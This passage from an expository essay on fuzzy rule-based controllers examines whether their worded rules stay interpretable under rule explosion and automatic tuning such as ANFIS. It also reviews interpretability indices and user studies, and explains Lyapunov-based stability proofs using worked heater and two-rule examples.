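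In a response printed with the comment, Jang replied that the 1993 paper concerned only the calculation of an output from given inputs, not training. He added that a designer could avoid the problem by giving every rule its own membership functions. That solves the mathematical problem, but a person can then no longer learn what "hot" means once and apply it to every rule. The dispute shows that a readable rule base has a structural property that an arbitrary network lacks, which is that its rules share membership functions. A designer who wants to keep that property has to protect it during tuning.

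*Extending the functional equivalence of radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* (Hunt, Haas and Murray-Smith, 1996) used a more general kind of network to widen the equivalence to the full Takagi-Sugeno controller, whose rules have formulas in their conclusions. It also removed some of the earlier restrictions.

### What a label adds

In 1976, shortly after the steam engine experiments, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding. He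 called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term the researcher Melanie Mitchell later borrowed to describe a common fallacy in thinking about AI, as the essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

The heater passes McDermott's test fairly well. If the designer renames "too cold" as G0034, the controller's orders do not change, and an inspector can still tell what G0034 stands for from its curve, which is at 0 when the tank is on target and rises to 1 when the tank is 10 degrees below. The original name implies no more than that. The version in which "on target" peaks 1 degree away from the target fails the test, because the name hides the error. Names that imply more are harder to check. If a train controller had a term called "safe distance", its curve would show which distances the designer considered safe, but an inspector would need evidence about brakes and track to know whether the designer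 was right.

Mamdani gave the best defence of the labels in his 1994 reply to Elkan. He argued that when engineers tune a PID controller, each constant affects the response everywhere. In a fuzzy controller, they can adjust the response in one region and affect only that region and its neighbours, while the blending between rules keeps the whole response smooth.

Suppose the heater's tank recovers too slowly when it is cold but behaves well when it is hot. The engineer can easily find the rule for "too cold, steady" in the table and raise its order from 50 to 80. In the original design, a steady tank 4 degrees too cold then gets an extra 32 points of power instead of 20, while one 4 degrees too hot still gets a cut of 20. In the formula, raising the first constant from 5 to 8 would give the cold tank the same 32 points but would also increase the hot tank's cut to 32. The label "too cold"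 thus gives the engineer useful information about where a change will take effect, which the constant 5 does not.

Elkan, Mamdani's opponent in this debate, agreed with much of this. He noted that engineers often have to improve a system when they know only how well it performs as a whole, and that a small, simple rule base makes it easier to find a change that helps without causing problems elsewhere. Other methods can offer the same benefit. With gain scheduling, for instance, engineers give a PID controller different constants for different regions, and they can label those regions too.

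Local shaping also has drawbacks. Jantzen observed that the effect of each setting on a machine's speed of response and overshoot is harder to judge in a fuzzy controller than in a PID controller, because a fuzzy controller has more settings and usually responds nonlinearly. With only three terms for each input, changing one rule also affects a wide range of readings. The revised rule for "too cold, steady" affects nearly every reading at which the tank is too cold. At the usual reading, where the heater used to cut the power by five points, it now raises it by one. To avoid changing the response at that reading, the engineer would have to divide "too cold" or "warming" into finer terms, and each new term adds more rules to read.

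## What more inputs and automatic tuning did to readability

The heater can manage with nine rules because it has only two inputs with three terms each. A complete rule base has a rule for every combination of terms, so its size is the product of the numbers of terms. NI's *complete rule bases*, a page of documentation for engineering software, gives the example of a controller that steers a vehicle. With five terms for the vehicle's position and seven for its orientation, the controller has 35 rules. If there are n terms for each of m inputs, the number of rules is nᵐ:

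| Inputs | Rules with three terms each | Rules with seven terms each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 3 | 27 | 343 |
| 4 | 81 | 2,401 |
| 6 | 729 | 117,649 |

Reading all 117,649 rules once, at ten seconds each, would take 41 eight-hour days. Checking them against each other would take far longer. NI recommends a table like the heater's for finding contradictory rules, but only for small rule bases. Six inputs with seven terms each would fill 2,401 tables of 49 rules. *Comment on "Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration"* (Dick, Kandel and Combs, 1999) described this growth in the number of rules as one of the key problems facing fuzzy systems theory.

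### Shorter rule bases and what they hide

An expert can shorten the list of rules by leaving an input out of a rule. Assilian's rule for cutting the heat when the steam pressure was far too high did not include the engine's speed, so it applied at every speed. Leaving out an input makes a rule easier to read, but the rule is correct only if that input makes no difference.

Engineers can also leave out combinations of terms. NI then requires a default output for readings at which no rule applies. In *Towards Sparse Rule Base Generation for Fuzzy Rule Interpolation*, Tan, Li and colleagues describe methods that fill such gaps by interpolating between neighbouring rules and delete rules the neighbours can replace. The rule list gets shorter, but a reader can no longer tell from it what the controller does in the gaps.

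A recent desalination model has such a gap. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2025) used 709 laboratory measurements to predict how fast water passes through a membrane. Two of the nine original inputs had only two possible values. Even with three terms for each of the other seven, a complete rule base would have needed 8,748 rules. The researchers combined several inputs using standard formulas from membrane science and built a separate model for each membrane arrangement. That left three inputs (molecular weight, pressure difference and flow velocity) and 27 rules, of which they deleted 12 that the data rarely activated.

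None of the remaining 15 rules covers a high molecular weight together with a high pressure difference. The model still makes predictions there, because its bell-shaped membership functions never reach zero. If the velocity is low, the two nearest rules each fit to a degree of about 0.0003. The weighted average divides by the sum of these weights, so each rule supplies about half of the prediction, and the result looks the same as a prediction from rules that fit well.

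In a hierarchy, several small rule bases each handle a few inputs and pass on their results. Six inputs with seven terms each would then need five two-input rule bases, or 245 rules in all. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, writes the simplest case as

f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z))

This only works if the combined value h keeps all the information about y and z that g's output depends on. Suppose the heater gets a third input, the flow of cold water into the tank. The existing nine rules could produce a "need for heat", which nine more rules would combine with the flow, making 18 rules instead of 27. But the need for heat is −5 both when the tank is 4 degrees too cold and warming at half a degree a minute, and when it is 1 degree too hot and steady. The second set of rules has to treat these cases alike, even if an operator would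 respond differently to a rush of cold water in each. Hüllermeier adds that hierarchies are hard to design, have not caught on in practice and may be even harder to interpret.

A clustering algorithm groups similar measurements and makes one rule from each group, so the designer can choose how many rules there are. But each rule has its own membership functions, so the same word can mean different things in different rules. Khaled and colleagues built a clustered model of the desalination data that had 18 rules after simplification. To the one decimal place they print, only four of the 18 rules are distinct. The four membership functions for molecular weight have centres at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1 on a standardised scale and widths from 0.3 to 1.2, so it would be hard to give them four distinct names.

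### Why working controllers stayed small

Most engineers whose fuzzy controllers went into use had avoided the problem. In his 1994 survey of the literature, Elkan found that almost all deployed controllers had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. Their rules went directly from sensor readings to actuator settings, without using one another's conclusions or a deeper model of the machine. Engineers or learning algorithms had tuned their numbers in small steps. A complete rule base of under 100 rules has room for only two inputs with seven terms each, or four inputs with three terms each.

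Elkan credited the controllers' success to these features, not to fuzzy logic. He also proved that fuzzy logic collapses to two truth values if a certain plausible rule of equivalence holds. He considered this harmless in controllers, because they do not chain their rules into long inferences.

Berenji attributed the small number of rules to fuzzy sets and interpolation. He also pointed to newer controllers with several levels, such as a helicopter controller built by Michio Sugeno's group in Tokyo. He noted that engineers can often compile a two-step chain into a single rule with more conditions.

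In his rejoinder, Elkan agreed that interpolation was an important advantage. But interpolation only blends rules for nearby readings, and he found it difficult to see how it could reduce the knowledge required by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would still leave about 12,000 of the 117,649 rules. Elkan had the stronger argument about larger systems, because fuzzy sets keep a two-input controller short but do not stop the number of rules from multiplying with each new input. Compiling a chain into one rule adds conditions to that rule, which causes the same growth.

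### How learning redefines the words

Automatic tuning can make even a short rule base hard to read. The best-known method is ANFIS, short for "adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system". Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, combined rules written by people with recorded examples of inputs and the outputs they should produce. The method works on a Takagi-Sugeno controller in repeated rounds:

1. The computer holds the membership functions fixed and calculates the conclusions that give the smallest total squared error on the examples.
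2. It then holds the conclusions fixed and moves the centre and width of each membership function slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

If the membership functions are bell-shaped and the conclusions are constants, each example moves a rule's centre in proportion to

(wanted output − actual output) × (rule's output − actual output) × rule's share of the total weight × (reading − centre)

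When the actual output is too low, the tuning formula moves a rule with a higher output towards the reading and a rule with a lower output away from it, regardless of what the rule's word means.

A small invented example shows the effect. The readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the wanted output is always ten times the reading. There are two rules, one for "small" and one for "medium". Their membership functions start with centres at 2 and 4 and cross at a degree of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the widths stay fixed. The table gives the best conclusions for four positions of the centres, along with the typical (root mean square) error:

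| Centre of "small" | Centre of "medium" | Degree of 3 in each term | Output for "small" | Output for "medium" | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 14 | 46 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 9 | 51 | 1.9 |
| 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.96 | −3 | 63 | 0.6 |
| 2.875 | 3.125 | 0.99 | −30 | 90 | 0.2 |

The blend of two such rules follows an S-shaped curve, which becomes straighter in the middle as the centres approach each other. Since the wanted outputs lie on a straight line, each round of training brings the two terms closer together. By the last row, the rules are "if small, output −30" and "if medium, output 90", although no example calls for an output below 10 or above 50. The system is accurate only because it always averages the two rules. (With formulas as conclusions, one rule could fit a straight line by itself, but a parabola would push the terms together in the same way.)

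Terms can even swap meanings if the algorithm tunes only the membership functions. Suppose an expert gets two rules backwards and writes "if small, output 10" and "if medium, output 30", when the machine needs 30 at a reading of 2 and 10 at a reading of 4. With the same curves as before, both outputs are wrong by 18.8. The error falls to 10 as the algorithm moves both centres to 3, and then to 1.2 as they pass each other and "small" comes to peak at 4 and "medium" at 2. The system now works because the algorithm has swapped the meanings of the two words, but someone reading the rules would still find them backwards.

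ANFIS would avoid this swap because its first step would correct the two outputs. Other methods lack that step. According to *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2019), Karr was the first to tune fuzzy controllers with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate designs by selection, recombination and mutation. Karr's algorithm searched for better membership functions for the input and output words, so it could make up for a wrong rule only by redefining the words in it.

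Ordinary checks on training do not catch overlapping or swapped terms. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, documentation for the company's ANFIS software, recommends testing the system on separate data and, if it has begun to overfit, keeping the membership functions that gave the lowest error on that data. Systems with either problem would do very well on such a test.

### Hüllermeier's objection

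Hüllermeier accepts that people can understand a small fuzzy model written by an expert. But he calls it a "myth" that fuzzy models learned from data are equally interpretable. He thinks they are no more interpretable than other kinds of model, and often less so.

Hüllermeier's main reason is that the person changes from a "producer" of the model to a "consumer" of it. An expert who writes "high temperature" already knows what she means by it. A learning algorithm fits its curves to a random sample of data, so a few outliers can shift them, and it is designed to predict accurately rather than to produce meaningful words. Even if a curve happens to suit a word, users may disagree about which word that is. Hüllermeier adds that developers rarely discuss what they will show the user. Showing the membership functions may overwhelm people with technical detail, while showing the words alone is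 useful only if they fit the curves.

Hüllermeier also describes a compromise in which an expert writes the rules and an algorithm adjusts the numbers. He reports that this worked well in a textile application, where eight rules predict the strength of a colour from dye concentration, temperature and time. The compromise keeps the rule base small, but "small" and "medium" swapped places under this same arrangement, so someone still has to inspect the curves after tuning.

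He further argues that many individually clear rules can interact in ways that are hard to take in as a whole. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, found a way to measure this. They worked with fuzzy classifiers, which assign each case to the class named by the best-fitting rule, and converted them into exactly equivalent crisp rules, which either apply or do not. One of their examples has three fuzzy rules:

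- If X₁ is low, choose class 0.
- If X₂ is high, choose class 1.
- If X₁ is high, choose class 2.

Where X₁ is partly low and X₂ partly high, the choice depends on which is truer. Once the researchers had spelled out every such case, the three rules had become six. With N fuzzy rules there can be up to N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ crisp ones, which is 5,120 for ten rules and over ten million for 20. The actual numbers were lower but varied widely:

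| Data | Fuzzy rules | Equivalent crisp rules | Crisp rules if each must cover a simple box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Appendicitis | 6 | 69 | 501 |
| Appendicitis | 10 | 571 | 8,192 |
| Vehicles | 10 | 1,024 | 372,944 |

A standard program for learning crisp rules sorted the vehicles with only 16 rules and was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the fuzzy classifier. Fuzzy rules sometimes do better. On a dataset called "magic", a decision tree needed 1,336 rules to match the accuracy of a fuzzy classifier equivalent to 143 rules.

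These counts show that the length of a fuzzy rule base is a poor guide to how complicated its decisions are. Nobody has to read all 1,024 rules, though, and the fuzzy version may well be the best short description. The same figures would not apply to controllers, which blend their rules instead of picking one, but their outputs also depend on how well several rules fit at once.

Many researchers disagree with Hüllermeier. Fernandez and colleagues credit fuzzy rule-based systems with "intrinsic understandability" and want to use evolutionary algorithms to balance it against accuracy. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed several fuzzy systems whose designers called them interpretable, and found that the designers had generally assumed this rather than measured it. Hüllermeier did not measure it either, and relies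 on arguments rather than tests with human readers. The arithmetic above strongly supports his weaker claim, that learning can destroy the meaning of the words. He also makes a stronger claim, that learned fuzzy models are no more interpretable than any others, and whether it holds depends on how the models are trained.

### Keeping the terms distinct

Researchers had begun to address this problem by 1996, when Lotfi, Andersen and Tsoi published *Interpretation preservation of adaptive fuzzy inference systems*, a paper on training under constraints. Typical constraints require neighbouring terms to be different enough to justify separate names, and every reading to belong to at least one term. Silva and colleagues cite an argument that many such constraints hold automatically in a "strong fuzzy partition", where the degrees of membership at every reading add up to 1. The heater's triangles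 meet this condition, but the last row of the training example does not, because a reading of 3 belongs to both terms to the degree 0.99.

Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, measured what it costs to keep terms distinct. They trained systems with five rules on nine public datasets, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. They scored each pair of neighbouring terms by

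√[(difference in centres)² + (difference in widths)²]

Ordinary ANFIS had average scores between 0.08 and 0.16. The researchers then added a step to each training round to move the centres until the score approached a target. This raised the average to 0.50 on all nine datasets.

They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. R² fell most on a dataset about aerofoil noise, from 0.56 to 0.43. It fell by only 0.01 or 0.02 on six datasets, did not change on one, and rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on another. A simpler method, which adds a penalty for indistinct terms to the training error, did much worse. On data from a power plant, that method reached a score above 0.25 only when R² dropped below 0.8, while the new method kept R² at 0.92.

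These results suggest that terms can often be kept distinct with little loss of accuracy, but the score is a lenient test of distinctness. Five centres between 0 and 1 can have an average gap of at most 0.25 between neighbouring centres, so at least half of a score of 0.50 must come from differences in width. A narrow curve inside a wide one can score well and still be hard to name. The new method also used a different shape of curve from ordinary ANFIS, so the change in accuracy is not due to the constraint alone.

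The constraints also become harder to satisfy as the rule base grows. When Khaled and colleagues tried 50 rules, they could not keep all the terms distinct without leaving gaps between them or losing their meaning. *HyperANFIS* (2026) lists recent systems that try to address this by selecting the important rules and removing similar ones, or by letting each rule ignore some of the inputs.

In the desalination study, the same team was stricter and did not let the algorithm change the terms at all. "Low", "medium" and "high" stayed evenly spaced, and the computer adjusted only the formulas in the conclusions. This did not reduce accuracy. The average error was 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for the clustered model, and in absolute terms the two models' errors were almost equal.

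But fixing the words did not settle what the rules meant. Tuning had cut the error from 32% to 7% by changing all 15 formulas. In the rule for readings that are medium on all three inputs, the coefficient for pressure difference went from 1.86 to −0.29. On its own, the tuned rule predicts that more pressure pushes less water through the membrane, which contradicts the formula the researchers had used to choose that input. The blended prediction can still rise with pressure as neighbouring rules gain weight, so a membrane engineer could not tell from that rule whether the model was wrong.

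## Whether people could use the rules to predict behaviour and catch errors

Readable rules help with safety only if people can use them to predict what a system will do, or to notice that it will do something wrong. Testing this requires an experiment that compares how accurately people with and without the rules answer questions about the system's behaviour. Fuzzy researchers instead mostly wrote formulas that score a rule base without involving a reader.

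### Scores for rule bases

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sorted these scores, known as interpretability indices, into four groups:

| | Applied to the rules | Applied to the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of membership functions, number of inputs |
| **Meaning** | No contradictions, few rules active at once, clear rule structure, agreement with what the rules describe | Every reading covered, every term fully true somewhere, terms distinct, degrees adding up to about 1 |

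Most researchers used the counts in the top row. Gacto and colleagues found no widely accepted measures for the bottom row. Their table of earlier work has 45 entries, but only six concern control, and the rest concern classification or numerical prediction.

Counting is sensible because, as Alonso, Castiello and Mencar point out in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, people can hold only a few items in short-term memory. They report advice to use at most nine terms for each input. But a count is weak evidence that a reader will understand the system. The heater has nine rules, 18 conditions, two inputs and six membership functions. Its rules do not contradict each other, and its triangles meet all the conditions in the table. If the designer reverses the sign of all nine orders, the controller will heat a tank that is already too hot, yet none of those scores will change. Nor do the scores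 measure how easy the fault is to find, though anyone who reads the rules would probably notice it at once.

Agreement with ordinary meaning comes closer to what matters. Researchers call this cointension, which means that a fuzzy set and the reader's own idea of the word pick out roughly the same things. One index measures cointension for classifiers by checking whether the rule base obeys certain laws of logic, on the assumption that readers expect rules to behave logically. It is still calculated without consulting any readers. Another index, by Gacto's group, measures how far tuning has moved and reshaped the original membership functions. It should detect a case like the earlier one in which "small" and "medium" swapped places, provided that the original curves were right.

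Researchers have nevertheless used index scores as evidence that people will understand a system. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) compared a single large rule base for recommending careers with a hierarchy of four smaller ones. The hierarchy scored 0.4932 and the single rule base 0.0642, and the researchers concluded that the hierarchy could be more interpretable. Each of the four parts also scored 0.4932, so the overall score did not account for having to follow a result from one part to the next. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues likewise assume that a classifier with fewer equivalent crisp rules is easier to interpret.

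### When several rules apply at once

In *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, the fuzzy-systems researchers Mendel and Bonissone (2021) argued that when many rules fire together, a list of those rules does not explain the output. Such lists are a common way of explaining fuzzy systems.

For example, at the heater's usual reading, with the tank warming at 0.5 degrees a minute, the controller cuts the power by five points. If the tank is warming at 0.3 degrees a minute instead, the same four rules apply, but the controller raises the power by five points. An operator who asked for the active rules would get the same list both times. Adding each rule's weight to the list would distinguish the two cases, but the operator would then have to calculate the change in power.

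Naming only the strongest rule can be worse. *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems* gives the example of a flower classified as *Iris setosa* because its petals and sepals are all short and narrow. This explanation works if the system picks the class named by the best-fitting rule. In the heater, the strongest rule at the slower warming rate is "on target, steady", with a weight of 0.42. Its output is no change in power, so it does not explain the rise.

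The problem grows with the number of inputs. With triangles like the heater's, each input's reading usually falls between two terms, so four rules apply at once with two inputs, 16 with four and 64 with six.

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar list two criteria that would limit the problem. One rule should dominate in each region, and at every reading at least one rule should have a weight above some threshold, usually 0.5. At the heater's usual reading, the largest weight is only 0.3, and across 39% of its range no rule reaches 0.5. The designer could meet the criteria by making the terms overlap less, which would make single outputs easier to explain, but the controller would then switch more abruptly from one rule to the next.

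### Studies with readers

Some researchers working on other kinds of systems also neglect the people who read the explanations. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 62 articles on explainable agents and robots. The review found that 97% of the articles said explanations meet a user need, but 41% had not tested their explanations on users.

In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used indices. They received a "huge diversity of answers", although they found by careful comparison that some groups of users had similar views. They concluded that no single numerical index would win wide acceptance, and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user. *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* built on the poll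 to propose a framework for such an index. The poll is good evidence against a universal score, but people who disagree about which rule base is clearer can still be equally good or bad at predicting its output.

*An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language* (Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues, 2017) reports another web survey, on fuzzy systems that classify leaves. An expert wrote a textual interpretation, and the results encouraged the researchers to study how computers could generate such texts. If people need such a text, the worded rules are not a sufficient explanation by themselves.

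Silva and colleagues describe a test with right answers from research on word meanings. A model groups words that it treats as related. Readers see the top five words from one group and an intruder, and try to pick out the intruder. For example, "quickly" is the intruder among "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet". If they succeed, the group means something to them. Researchers could adapt the test to fuzzy control by asking operators to sort temperatures into "warm" and "hot" and comparing their answers with the membership functions.

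Studies of ordinary, crisp rules have used questions with right answers, and the results are more encouraging:

- *RuleMatrix* (2018) gave nine people an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They answered most of the questions correctly and took about 15 minutes over 12 tasks. One of them had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold together.
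- *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) asked 24 students, nearly all of them graduates, to read rules and their outcomes from a display. Most answered every question correctly.
- *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) sent a quiz to 70 undergraduates from a machine learning class, who used several kinds of rule model to make predictions. Ordered lists joined by "else if" seemed harder to follow than unordered rules. The researchers had chosen the dataset that gave the smallest models, to make the task easier.

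People with some training can evidently read short lists of crisp rules and apply them. But the participants in these three studies did not have to blend the outputs of several rules. None of the studies involved a controller, and no participants were asked to find a faulty rule.

### Insulin advice from faulty rules

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar say the most important reason to adopt interpretable fuzzy models is that they can convince users that a model is reliable. This is an advantage only when the model is reliable. Van der Waa and colleagues measured separately whether explanations convinced people and whether they helped people decide correctly.

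The two experiments used an invented system that advised people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on factors such as exercise, alcohol, sleep and temperature. Volunteers without diabetes imagined that they were patients. One group received if-then explanations stating the threshold behind each piece of advice, another received similar past cases, and a third received only the advice. Each experiment had 45 participants, about 15 per group.

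In the first experiment, participants practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The if-then group was clearly better at naming the factor, but it was not significantly better at predicting the advice. Differences between the groups accounted for about 41% of the variation in the factor-naming scores. The if-then group also felt they understood the system better, but across all participants this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007). The researchers suspected that the advice was too intuitive to leave much room for improvement, since people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time.

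The second experiment is closer to the situation of an inspector with a bad rule base. The researchers gave the system three wrong thresholds. For example, it recommended more insulin only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Its advice was right in two thirds of the practice cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. In the 30 test cases that followed, the if-then group followed the advice more often than the group without explanations. This result is fragile (p = 0.049), and the researchers reached it after excluding one participant who had followed only a third of the advice. Explanations that used past cases had a stronger effect (p < 0.001). Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions.

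So people who could read a wrong threshold on the screen did not use the advice noticeably better. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The participants also saw one explanation at a time, and an engineer who has a controller's whole rule table and knows the machine may do better.

### A clear model that overlooked something

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger tests, with 3,800 participants in four experiments and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants in the first experiment were recruited online from across the United States. The task was to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. The formula used either two features or eight,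 and only some participants could see it. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's price estimates. The test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. But people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price slightly less than those who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same pattern, with effects of about 1.0 and 0.3 standard deviations. In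 both experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features made larger errors on typical apartments than the other groups that had a model.

The readable formula made the same people better at prediction and slightly worse at detecting errors. A claim that operators will catch a controller's mistakes therefore needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that they can predict its output.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's details had overloaded people and distracted them from the unusual apartments.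 Someone checking a fuzzy controller could similarly list the machine's unusual states and decide what the controller should do in each before looking at its rules.

How easily a reader can catch a mistake also depends on what kind it is. The apartment formula left something out, much as Assilian's steam engine rules left out the water level, but none of its numbers was absurd in itself. A reader who checks a rule base line by line can easily miss such an omission. A mistyped order in the heater's table should be easier to spot, but neither the apartment study nor the insulin study measured how often people catch such errors.

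Both studies used laypeople, who might get less from an explanation than professionals would. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations with ten sonographers, who estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The researchers' model explained its estimates by pointing to typical examples. The sonographers' average error was 23.5 days without the model and 15.7 days when they saw its predictions. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

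## Why stability had to be proved by other means

Predicting a fuzzy controller's outputs is not enough to show that the machine will settle at its target, because that also depends on how the machine responds to them. The nine-rule heater is an example of how much a delay can matter.

Suppose the controller acts once a minute, and each extra percentage point of power warms the tank by 0.01 degrees a minute. The tank starts out steady and half a degree too cold. If the sensor registers every change at once, the error shrinks to 0.18 degrees after 10 minutes and 0.05 degrees after 20, with no overshoot. If the sensor lags by five minutes, the controller keeps adding heat after the tank passes its target. The tank is 0.6 degrees too hot after 11 minutes and 2.3 degrees too cold after 21, and the swings keep growing until the heater reaches its limits. The rules are the same in both cases, and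 each command suits the sensor reading it responds to.

Giron-Sierra and Ortega's *A Survey of Stability of Fuzzy Logic Control with Aerospace Applications* (2002) came out of a European Space Agency project. It noted some reluctance to use fuzzy control in aerospace because of doubts about stability, while engineers regarded the PID controller as safe in practice.

### Two stable rules, one unstable system

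An engineer might hope to solve the problem by checking how the machine behaves under each rule separately. A small example shows why this isn't enough. Each of two rules gives the next reading from the present and previous ones:

- "Keep" rule: next = present − ½ × previous
- "Flip" rule: next = −present − ½ × previous

In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, the keep rule is A₁ = (1, −0.5; 1, 0) and the flip rule is A₂ = (−1, −0.5; 1, 0). Each matrix multiplies the pair (present, previous) to give the next pair. A system of this kind is stable if all the eigenvalues of its matrix, which act as its growth factors per step, are smaller than 1 in size. Here they are all about 0.71. The table starts from a present reading of 1 and a previous reading of 0:

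| Step | Keep rule only | Flip rule only | Alternating, keep first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −5.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.56 |

Two alternating steps multiply the state by the matrix A₂A₁ = (−1.5, 0.5; 1, −0.5). Its eigenvalues are −1.87 and −0.13, so every two steps one component of the state changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.87.

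*Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems* (Kosko, 1998) credits Kazuo Tanaka with first showing that stable rules can form an unstable system, and cites his 1992 paper with Michio Sugeno. *Fuzzy Control Systems Design and Analysis* (Tanaka and Wang, 2001) gives these two matrices in a fuzzy system that uses the keep rule if the previous reading is "small" and the flip rule if it is "big". The system blends the rules according to the readings, so the rules need not alternate strictly. It is still unstable from some starting points, such as a present reading of 0.90 and a previous one of −0.70, though it is stable close to zero.

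Straight-line membership functions reproduce this behaviour if the two terms cross at zero, where each rule has half the weight, and only one rule applies beyond −1 and 1. Starting from 0.90 and −0.70, the reading reaches −3.6 after 14 steps. By then the flip rule applies twice as often as the keep rule, and the swings grow by a factor of 1.41 every three steps. If both starting values are halved, the reading shrinks to −0.09 after six steps.

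Tanaka and Wang also varied the width of the overlap between "small" and "big". The wider the overlap, the larger the set of starting points from which the system settled. The choice of curves could therefore determine whether the system settled, even with the same rules.

### A quantity that always falls

The method that solved this problem goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it must come to rest at the bottom, whatever path it takes. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. An engineer who finds one has proved stability without tracing every possible movement of the machine.

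Each rule in the example has such a function. If x is the present reading and y the previous one, x² + (x − y)² halves at every step under the keep rule, and x² + (x + y)² halves at every step under the flip rule. But if x and y are both 1, applying the flip rule once raises the keep rule's function from 1 to 8.5. The whole system needs one function that decreases under both rules, and no function of this quadratic form does so here.

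Tanaka, Sugeno and Wang turned the search for a shared function into a design method:

1. The engineer describes the machine itself with Takagi-Sugeno rules, such as "if the angle is about zero, the next state is Aᵢx + Bᵢu". Here x is the list of quantities that describe the machine's state, and u is the controller's order.
2. The controller uses the same conditions, with a formula u = −Fᵢx in each conclusion.
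3. A computer looks for a matrix P that makes V(x) = xᵀPx a Lyapunov function for every rule at once.

For rules without a controller, as in the keep-and-flip example, the third step requires V to be positive away from zero and

AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P < 0 for every rule i

where "< 0" means that the matrix on the left lowers V from any state other than zero. This is enough to cover all the blends as well. If the rules have weights hᵢ that add up to 1, the next state is the weighted average of the states Aᵢx. Because V is bowl-shaped, its value at an average cannot exceed the average of its values:

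V(Σ hᵢAᵢx) ≤ Σ hᵢV(Aᵢx) < Σ hᵢV(x) = V(x)

Adding a controller also adds combinations to check, because one rule of the machine model can overlap with a different rule of the controller. With r rules, there are up to r(r + 1)/2 inequalities, or 1,225 for 49 rules. Engineers used to look for a matrix P that satisfied them all largely by trial and error. Tanaka and Wang explain that these are linear matrix inequalities, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently, either finding a P or establishing that none exists.

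They then added a controller to the keep-and-flip system. When the previous reading is small, it orders −0.15x + 0.325y, and when the previous reading is big, it orders 1.85x + 0.325y. With the order added to the next reading, both rules lead to

next = 0.85 × present − 0.175 × previous

The two rules are now the same, so switching between them is no longer dangerous. This worked because the control input affected the machine in the same way under both rules. In a harder version, where the input's effect differed between the rules, a computer found a P that satisfied all the inequalities.

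### What the proof leaves out

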